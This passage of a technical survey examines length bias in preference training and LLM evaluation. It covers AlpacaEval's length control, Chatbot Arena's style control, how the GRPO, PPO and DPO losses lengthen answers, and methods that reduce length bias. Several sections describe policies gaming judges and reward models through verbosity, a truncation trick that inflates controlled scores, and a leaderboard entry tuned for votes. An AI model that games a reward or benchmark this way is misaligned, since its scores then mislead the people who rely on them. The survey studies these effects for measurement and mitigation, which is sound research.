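Each policy has its own value of a. When the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm is zero, so the win rate depends only on a. With made-up values of a = 0.62 and b = 1, a policy whose summaries are 25% longer than the references would win 70% of the time, but only 65% at equal length.

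Those values roughly reproduce the real result. Controlling for length lowered the policies' win rates against the references by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between that policy and a supervised model of the same size.

The two figures are consistent only if adjusting for length also raised the supervised model's win rate. Even a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters won just 43% of its comparisons, so the gap between the policy and the supervised model at 6.7 billion was probably at least 27 points. A third of that is 9 points, but the policy's win rate fell by only about 5. The supervised summaries presumably gained because they were shorter than the references.

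A third is far below the 73% and 98% that Singhal and colleagues found with their length buckets on RLCD and WebGPT, but they measured reward, while Stiennon and colleagues measured people's choices. The summarization task also left little room for length to grow. Summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, and the researchers kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length.

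"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also compares models at similar lengths on news articles, which its policy had never trained to summarize. The policy nearly matched a T5 model fine-tuned on news summaries. It probably would not have done so if it had only learned to write more.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Most later work replaces human judges with a language model, which has its own length bias. In AlpacaEval, a model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

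The benchmark's developers did not control for length at first, because people had shown a similar bias on the data they analyzed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could gain from the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore added a correction. They model each of the judge's decisions as

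log-odds(model wins on instruction x) = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ(x)

The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1. The second term is therefore 0.76 × φ when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 × φ when it is two longer, and it barely grows beyond that. In the third term, γ(x) describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ describes how much that difficulty matters for the model.

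Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other three numbers separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the predictions over the 805 instructions.

Here is a made-up example with three instructions, where θ = −0.3, φ = 0.8 and s = 200 tokens:

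| Extra tokens | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | Win rate without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +400 | +0.77 | +0.2 | 66% | 48% |
| +200 | +0.61 | −0.4 | 48% | 33% |
| −100 | −0.37 | +0.3 | 41% | 50% |
| Average | | | 52% | 44% |

The model seems slightly better than the baseline, but by this estimate it would lose more often than it wins if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction can also raise the model's chances of winning, as it does on the third instruction, where the model's answer was shorter.

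The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a result of 44% into 56%. Dividing a score by length would not preserve these properties.

#### Asking for longer answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. A good metric should give a model similar scores under both prompts, since the model itself is the same.

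| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Controlled: concise | Controlled: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 10. Across the six models, controlling for length cut the typical variation between prompts from about 25% to 10% of each model's average score.

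However, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral are the two most favorable cases. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the controlled rate still changed by 12 points, only slightly less than the raw rate. Percentage-point changes tend to be small when win rates are near zero, so log-odds give a fairer comparison. On that scale, the correction removed 78% of the difference between the two prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, 42% for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and none for Alpaca.

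The remaining difference may be length bias that the regression missed. It may also be real, because a model that answers as concisely as possible will sometimes leave out something useful. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since nobody checked what the shorter answers left out.

#### Agreement with human voters

Correcting for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement has a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance.

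Chatbot Arena's own ranking did not control for length at the time. If its voters had favored long answers as strongly as the GPT-4 judge did, removing the judge's preference for length should have made the two rankings agree less. Instead they agreed more, which suggests that the judge favored length more than the voters did. The voters may still have had some length bias, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that human voters probably look at surface features too.

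Holding length equal changed the leaderboard substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained on preferences often fell. A Mistral model trained with DPO, which also chose the best of 16 answers, averaged 2,616 characters and dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think some developers of open models may have exploited the length bias. But the Mistral model kept most of its win rate, and much of the change in rankings came from models with short answers rising rather than models with long answers falling.

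### Where the correction can go wrong

#### Removing useful detail

Length is a mediator in the statistical sense, because the choice of model affects how long an answer is, and length affects the judge's decision. Dubois and colleagues treat any effect of the model that passes through length as unwanted and estimate what is left. This makes sense when the extra length is padding, but longer answers also tend to contain more useful detail.

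Suppose a judge's log-odds rise by 0.1 for each standard deviation of extra length, regardless of content, and by 0.2 for each standard deviation of useful detail. Suppose also that an answer one standard deviation longer has, on average, 0.75 standard deviations more detail. A regression that includes length but not detail gives length a coefficient of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.25. Setting the length difference to zero then removes all 0.25, although 60% of it was a reward for useful detail.

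The same problem affects the 2020 result. The policies trained on human feedback improved most on coverage, and covering more of a post usually takes more words, so some of the 5 points the adjustment removed may have been real improvement.

The length-controlled win rate can still overstate a policy's quality. The policy may have learned a confident tone or a formatting style that the judge likes, and if these features do not correlate closely with length, the regression attributes their effect to the model.

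#### Models that are always longer

Regression can separate a model's quality from the length of its answers only if the length difference varies. Suppose a policy's answers are about 1,000 tokens longer than the baseline's on every instruction, with a standard deviation of 200. Then d / s is around 5 and tanh(d / s) is practically 1 on almost every instruction, so the log-odds are always about θ + φ, apart from the instruction term. The regression can then estimate θ + φ, but not θ and φ separately. If the sum is 0.5, the policy may be no better than the baseline (θ = 0, φ = 0.5), which gives a controlled win rate of 50%, or its whole advantage may come from quality (θ = 0.5, φ = 0), which gives 62%.

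Statisticians call this a violation of positivity, because the estimate depends on some combinations that never occur, such as short answers from this policy. The length buckets on WebGPT had the same weakness. In AlpacaEval, the regression also includes a small penalty on φ, so it should favor the second explanation and correct very little. A policy that made all its answers much longer could keep most of its advantage. Few real models are this extreme, but RLHF tends to push policies in this direction.

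Comparing only answers of similar length does not solve the problem. One proposed metric, the length-balanced win rate, averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate on those where it is shorter. If a model's answers are almost always longer, the second win rate is calculated from only a few answers.

#### Deliberately bad short answers

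The penalty on φ is meant to prevent a form of cheating. A developer could truncate most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the truncated answers are both short and bad, a regression without the penalty attributes their losses to length. It then predicts a high win rate if every answer were as long as the baseline's.

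When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, while the controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's quality first and to length only afterwards. They report that the penalty made no noticeable difference to ordinary models.

The table compares four metrics on this test and two others. The first column of figures shows how many points the truncation trick added to the raw score of 3.7%.

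| Metric | Gain from truncation | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |

The length-normalized rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It was harder to game than the length-controlled rate but did slightly worse on the other two tests. The length-balanced rate was easy to game because a few good answers can make up a whole group.

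Truncation would not have benefited GPT-4 itself, because the older GPT-4 versions had length-controlled rates between 30% and 38% with complete answers, well above the 12.2% that truncation produced. The test mainly shows that the length-controlled rate can be far too high for a model whose short answers are its bad ones.

#### Everything else the judge likes

Controlling for length does not remove a judge's other preferences. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. The five models in that comparison ranked in the same order under all three judges, so the ranking was more reliable than the percentages.

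*Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between automatic judges' preferences and progress on more concrete measures of alignment. If that is right, a higher length-controlled win rate is evidence that the judge prefers the answers for reasons other than length, but not necessarily that they are more accurate or safer.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes avoid the problems of an automatic judge, but people can still reward length. Chatbot Arena turns its votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model one overall strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for the style of the two answers:

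log-odds(A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The four features z measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalized. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts for much more when both answers are short. Before normalization, the length feature is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

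Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise the win rate between two equally strong models from 50% to about 56%. Adding the formatting terms to the regression lowered the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249.

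Some ranks changed considerably. A lower number is better.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients are small. One reason is that long answers tend to have more formatting, so when the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect. The coefficient for lists, for example, rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

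#### A shared length coefficient

AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model, while style control fits a single length coefficient across all votes. The shared coefficient makes it easier to correct for length in models whose responses are always longer, because it can be estimated from votes about other models. The drawback is the assumption that length has the same effect everywhere.

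The assumption that length matters equally in every contest is doubtful. The blogger ascl1u analyzed Chatbot Arena votes and found that the coefficient for word count was 0.58 overall but only 0.14 when the two models were evenly matched. Part of the higher figure may arise because stronger models also write more, an effect LMSYS removes by controlling for each model's strength. But if length also matters less in close contests for other reasons, a single coefficient would overcorrect at the top of the leaderboard, where most contests are close.

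Like AlpacaEval, style control has difficulty separating length from useful detail. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

#### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, but it was a different model from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, changed their rules for model providers and added the public version to the leaderboard.

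The public version has done much worse. Arena (2026), as the site is now called, ranked it 255th of 422 models on November 18, 2026. Its score there appears to be adjusted for style, since other models' scores on the list match the style-controlled figures. Most of the models above it are newer, so the rank is not a fair comparison with the experimental entry in its first weeks. Without style control, Meta's two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, ranked 263rd and 275th in October. Style control therefore makes little difference for the downloadable version.

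The case shows why controlling for length doesn't replace knowing how developers trained a model. Optimizing for votes can change tone, friendliness and formatting as well as length, and a regression corrects only for the features it includes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended style control to emoji and the emotional tone of answers, after noticing that newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more expressive.

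### Length controls in use in 2026

The text leaderboard now shows style-controlled rankings by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much style matters for current models. The two sets of ranks below use the same votes, from October 2026.

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
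|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66 | 27 |

GPT-6.1 Sol gains 39 places with style control. Without style control, it trails Gemini 4 Argon by 82 points, so on the usual Elo scale voters would choose Gemini about 62% of the time. With style control, the gap is 37 points, or about 55%. More than half of Gemini's lead is therefore associated with length and formatting. Changes in rank somewhat exaggerate the changes in score, because dozens of models score within 30 points of each other.

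The adjustment doesn't suit every kind of task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search, and they made the unadjusted scores the default for search while they studied the difference. In May 2026, they used the same regression method to correct for two other biases in battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company.

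The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a leaderboard from the data company Scale, also analyzes the effect of style control. RLHF researchers still use AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, for example in the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues.

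## Is all length growth in training caused by a biased reward?

No, answers can also grow because of how the training loss weighs long and short answers, or because longer reasoning helps the model get more questions right. Limits on answer length can hide or distort the growth. Average length rises in much the same way in each case, so the rise alone doesn't show that the reward model is biased.

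### Dividing by answer length

GRPO gives each token its answer's standardized score divided by the number of tokens in the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this division makes wrong answers longer. Suppose a model answers a math question four times and is right twice, so right answers have a standardized score of 1 and wrong answers −1. The wrong answers are 100 and 400 tokens long.

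| Wrong answer | Standardized score | Push on each token, dividing by answer length | Push on each token, dividing by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |

When the loss is divided by answer length, the push against each token of the long wrong answer is a quarter as strong as the push against each token of the short one. With a constant divisor, the two are equal. Among right answers, dividing by length favors short ones because each of their tokens gets a stronger push.

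Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, uses a constant divisor and also stops dividing scores by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition math, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no KL penalty. Answers got longer under both versions while the reward was rising. After the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks.

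This comparison changes two things at once, and the second may also affect length. In experiments on the number puzzle Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that answer length grew faster and stayed higher when the algorithm divided scores by the standard deviation. Training only on below-average answers reproduced this growth, but training only on above-average answers did not.

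The loss can also make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model twice, changing only the loss. Answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers before and after an update. Both losses divide by length, but GSPO's clipping discards more updates from wrong answers than from right ones, so the bias toward short right answers dominates. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed this bias and made answers longer. In two text models, they were 1.5 and 1.6 times as long as under GSPO, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, rose from 11.8% to 14.7% in one and from 76.7% to 83.6% in the other.

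### Growth under a constant reward

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model on four olympiad problems it never solved. Answers got longer even though every one earned the same reward of −0.5, which ruled out the reward as a cause.

In their explanation, PPO carries the final reward back through the answer, shrinking it by 5% at each token, so the sum over all tokens is about 20 times the final reward. The code then averages over the whole answer. An answer of T tokens with a reward of −0.5 therefore has an average loss of about 20 × 0.5 / T, which is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. This assumes that the value model hasn't yet learned to predict failure.

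Fatemi and colleagues reject the argument about GRPO's divisor because the sum over tokens grows with the length that divides it. They argue that a below-average score lowers the probability of the stop token at the end of the answer, while an above-average score raises it. The Countdown result fits this account, but failed answers would drive the growth under either explanation.

When GRPO was trained on unsolved problems, answers instead collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. If every answer in a group fails, all the standardized scores are zero and only the KL term remains. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the smaller KL penalty on short answers. An exact KL penalty should not have this effect, since it is zero when the policy matches the reference model, including in length. The collapse may come from how the code estimates the penalty.

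### How DPO counts tokens

DPO compares two log ratios, each a sum over all the tokens in an answer:

DPO gap = beta × (sum over the preferred answer − sum over the rejected answer)

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes the implicit reward depend on length even when the labels don't. If every token has a log ratio of 0.05, a preferred answer of 200 tokens has a sum of 10 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a sum of 5. The gap is 5 × beta, although the two answers are identical per token. Their alternative, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from each answer:

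SamPO gap = beta × (sum over m random preferred tokens − sum over m random rejected tokens)

where m is the length of the shorter answer. In the example, both sums are 5 and the gap is zero.

DPO gives less weight to a pair as its gap grows, so Lu and colleagues are not quite right to say that pairs with an overestimated gap contribute more to training. More likely, answers get longer because DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer's tokens, and a longer answer has more of them. The log ratios can also average below zero, and then the extra tokens shrink the gap.

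The effect of the loss was tested by training a 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model on pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training, 40.6 after DPO and 49.7 after SamPO. Both runs used the same data, so the loss must have caused the difference.

On the full dataset, DPO lengthened the model's answers from 262 to 372 tokens and SamPO lengthened them to 339, so SamPO removed 30% of the growth. SamPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate, 17.6% compared with 15.0% for DPO. A version that averages the log ratios and then rescales them removed 81% of the growth, with a win rate of 14.5%. The loss evidently contributes to length growth in DPO, but the two corrections give very different estimates of how much.

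The effect also varies by dataset. With a smaller model, SamPO's answers were less than half as long as DPO's on HH (113 tokens against 250), but longer on the Reddit summaries (70 against 54). SamPO had the higher win rate on both.

### When longer reasoning helps

Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so longer answers get a higher average reward only if they are correct more often.

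Many of these recipes also drop the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate as the policy drifts, and that removing the penalty saves memory and computation. *DAPO* (2025) has no KL term, and *UloRL* (2025) follows it. Length growth in such runs therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty fails to restrain length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) kept the penalty and added a bonus for longer answers to offset it. Without the bonus, long reasoning developed in some settings but not in others.

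#### How much of the extra length is useful

A biased reward causes some of the length growth in training. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained families of policies that differed mainly in how strongly the training discouraged length. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best length-penalized version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no length penalty reached 19.5% with over 12,000. On the harder AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising across the whole range of lengths, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

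They also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. As responses grew longer, it was correct more often, even where the accuracy of individual answers fell. Individual answers also differed from the most common one more often. The extra tokens may therefore be worthwhile for a user who takes a majority vote, but wasteful for one who takes a single answer.

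The useful length also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Li and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that penalized answers over about 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, the penalized model used a quarter as many tokens and scored 86.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On the harder AIME 2024, it scored 32.5%, compared with 41.0%.

Other results suggest that more of the added length is wasted. In *ERR+* (2026), GRPO lengthened answers to multiple-choice science questions from 6,266 to 7,440 tokens, while accuracy barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%. Adding a reward for steps that resolve the model's uncertainty raised accuracy to 58.0% and reduced length to 5,109 tokens.

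Fatemi and colleagues gave two reasoning models a second phase of PPO on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. The two models' answers became 54% and 40% shorter. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three math benchmarks, but a large gain on science questions raised the average slightly.

Correct answers are often shorter than wrong ones, but the extra reasoning may not cause the mistakes, since hard problems produce both long answers and errors. To control for this, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared solutions that followed the same plan at different lengths. For most models, the correlation between length and accuracy nearly disappeared. Checking a result sometimes distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, but restating or elaborating on a step did not.

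Training with a checker does not always lengthen answers, either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that two models' median answer length fell during training on code. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO, but grew without limit when the reward came from a rubric and had no length penalty.

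### Length limits

A token limit can hide most or all of the growth in answer length. If half of a model's answers have 150 tokens and half have 250, the average is 200. Doubling every answer would raise the average to 400, but with a 256-token limit the measured average is 256. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that growth was visible only with a sufficiently high limit, which it set at 700 tokens.

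Length limits can also change what the model learns. If an answer reaches the limit before giving its result, a checker marks it wrong, so the limit acts as a hidden length penalty. In evaluation, the same effect can make long reasoning look less accurate than it is. Nohara and colleagues checked for this by raising their evaluation limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy still declined at long lengths, and most answers that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second.

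Measured length also depends on which answers researchers count. Nohara and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the shortest half of each group of answers. The method appeared to shorten answers early in training only because their code measured length after discarding the longer half.

### Tests that separate the causes

Four tests can help, though each answers a different question.

| Test | What it can show | Who ran it |
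|---|---|---|
| Correlate reward with length among answers to the same prompt | Whether longer answers earn more, but not whether they deserve it | Singhal and colleagues |
| Change only how the loss treats length | How much of the growth depends on the loss | Liu, Yin and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; Ahrabian and colleagues; Liu, Chen and colleagues, who also changed the score scaling |
| Reward length alone | How much of a win rate a policy can gain without a reward for content | Singhal and colleagues |
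| Compare accuracy at a fixed length | Whether the model improved in ways other than writing more | *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* and Nohara and colleagues ran related tests |

Neither study in the last row compares a model before and after training at the same length. The first holds the reasoning plan fixed, and the second compares policies with different average lengths. Singhal and colleagues come closer to the ideal test for chat models by using length buckets, but they measure reward instead of accuracy.

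Singhal and colleagues did not try a length-neutral loss. They used TRL, one of five open-source PPO implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues later found to divide the loss by answer length. This may have affected Singhal and colleagues' results, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the growth, because changing the reward was enough to stop or reverse it. When Singhal and colleagues trained the Stack reward model on data balanced for length, PPO shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148. The harmlessness reward didn't lengthen answers either.

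Dividing by answer length may even have limited length growth in these chat runs. If a 400-token answer has a standardized score of 1 and a 100-token answer has one of −1, the division makes the push toward each token of the long answer a quarter as strong as the push against each token of the short one. The GRPO objective that Li and colleagues give for their chat experiments has no such division, and their answers doubled in length. If their code matches the formula, the division can't have caused this growth.

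## What reduces length growth, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to limit length growth by changing the preference data, the reward model and the policy's objective. The most successful methods reduce the reward for length itself, so the policy can still improve in other ways. But some of them make the reward model less accurate or stop training from working, and they can also shorten answers that need to be long.

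### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by length. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

Another approach adds random pairs to the reward model's training data. Each new pair takes a question's losing answer and labels it a better answer to that question than the winning answer to a different one, so the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits its question. Winning answers are slightly longer on average, so the new pairs also slightly favor shorter answers, which may be part of why they help.

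The table shows the effect on the reward model and on the policy trained against it. The win rates are against standard PPO, according to AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

| Dataset | Preference data | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation of reward with length | Policy's answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no result | no result |
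| WebGPT | Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | Original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Random pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | Original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Random pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

On Stack, balancing made the policy's answers 42% shorter than standard PPO's, and they still won 57% of the time. The annotators probably favor long answers, so this is good evidence of a real improvement. But part of the advantage may come from finishing the answer, since the 256-token limit cut off most of the standard policy's answers.

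On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was 9 points less accurate than the original and did little better than guessing. Some loss is unavoidable, because the longer answer wins 55.7% of pairs and a reward model that ignores length can't use that information. But a drop this large suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length. Adding random pairs worked much better on this dataset, removing 70% of the length growth with almost no change in win rate.

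Neither method helped on RLCD. Random pairs reduced the correlation with length there, yet the policy's answers became longer than under standard PPO. Singhal and colleagues also tried training only on pairs on which the reward model had low confidence. This made the reward model less accurate on all three datasets, and the resulting policies won 44% to 50% of comparisons with standard PPO.

#### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

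Kim and colleagues used the rewritten answers from their test for length bias as new training data. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length with its meaning intact. The new data then includes a pair that labels B as better than the shortened A. Other pairs teach the model about content by comparing an answer with a version of the same length that omits details or alters facts. The method produced about 412,000 pairs in total.

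Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs raised its accuracy from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena comparisons that a much shorter answer had won. Using the fine-tuned reward model in PPO instead of the original reduced average answer length from 2,048 to 1,118 and raised the length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model from 19% to 37%.

PPO had not made answers longer in this setup, since the SFT model's answers already averaged 2,061. The experiment therefore shows that the method can shorten answers, but not that it prevents length growth. It is also unclear what the reward model learned about quality, because all the reward models in the comparison averaged between 48.6% and 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. The labels for the new pairs in which B wins come from a reward model's choices at equal length, not from people, so they may repeat that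 model's other mistakes.

### Separating length inside the reward model

A reward model can also learn the preference for length in a separate component, which developers remove before training the policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output layers, or heads, that share the rest of the network. One head produces a quality score and the other a length score. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people preferred, and the loss has two additional terms:

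length term = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

orthogonality term = |w_Q · w_L|

The length term pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward 0 and the length score's correlation with length toward 1. The orthogonality term, which uses the two heads' weights w_Q and w_L, encourages the heads to use different features of the text. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would minimize both terms, so the method normalizes the weights to prevent this. PPO then uses only the quality score.

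On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written and human-rated conversations, the quality score's correlation with length was only −0.03. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But it still tended to be higher for the longer answer in a pair. It ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer and only 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one. Since people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the quality model gave the longer answer a higher score in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. One likely reason this bias remained is that the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while these comparisons are between answers to the same prompt.

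#### Comparing policies at each length

*ODIN* trained policies with a range of settings and plotted each policy's score against its average answer length. The score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the SFT model, with GPT-4 as the judge. *ODIN* then compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the best score that any run of a method achieved at a given length. A method can't raise its front just by making answers longer, and one badly chosen setting doesn't make it look worse.

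The SFT model, Vicuna-7B, averaged 220 tokens per response. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality score did better than the best policies of similar length trained on the ordinary reward. This held with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm, even though the ordinary runs had more computation and could use a length penalty or a cap on the reward. Eight college students compared policies with similar average lengths and preferred those trained on the quality score. Their guidelines listed brevity as a criterion, but the similar lengths limit how much that could have affected their choices.

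#### A small model that learns the shortcut

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that trains a large and a small reward model together and multiplies their outputs to predict people's choices, a technique called a product of experts. The small model has a higher learning rate and noisy input that obscures the text's meaning, so it should learn simple patterns such as length and leave the rest to the large model. PPO then uses only the large model.

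Starting from an Alpaca model, ordinary PPO lengthened answers to HH prompts from 513 to 689 tokens. With the product of experts, answers grew to only 586 tokens, a 59% smaller increase. People preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell only modestly, from 0.18 to 0.14.

The method does not train the small model to learn length specifically. The small model's accuracy was within a point of the main model's at each of four sizes, so it may also have learned some of what makes an answer good.

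### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining the reward model is not always necessary. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate how an existing model's scores depend on length and subtract that part. For a large set of scored answers, they fit a smooth curve of reward against length, using a regression that gives more weight to answers of similar length. The corrected difference between two answers is

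corrected difference = r(A) − r(B) − (curve at A's length − curve at B's length)

For example, suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 2.9 and a 1,000-character answer scores 2.5. If the curve gives 2.6 and 2.0 at those lengths, the longer answer's expected lead is 0.6, but its actual lead is only 0.4. The corrected difference is −0.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

The method takes about 30 seconds to run on 300,000 answers using one processor. Across 33 reward models, it lowered the average absolute rank correlation with length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. Combining it with a fixed length penalty raised the average benchmark score by 3.1 points.

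Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. Compared with the original scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B, without making answers longer. DPO lowered the models' average on eight other benchmarks, but by less with the corrected scores.

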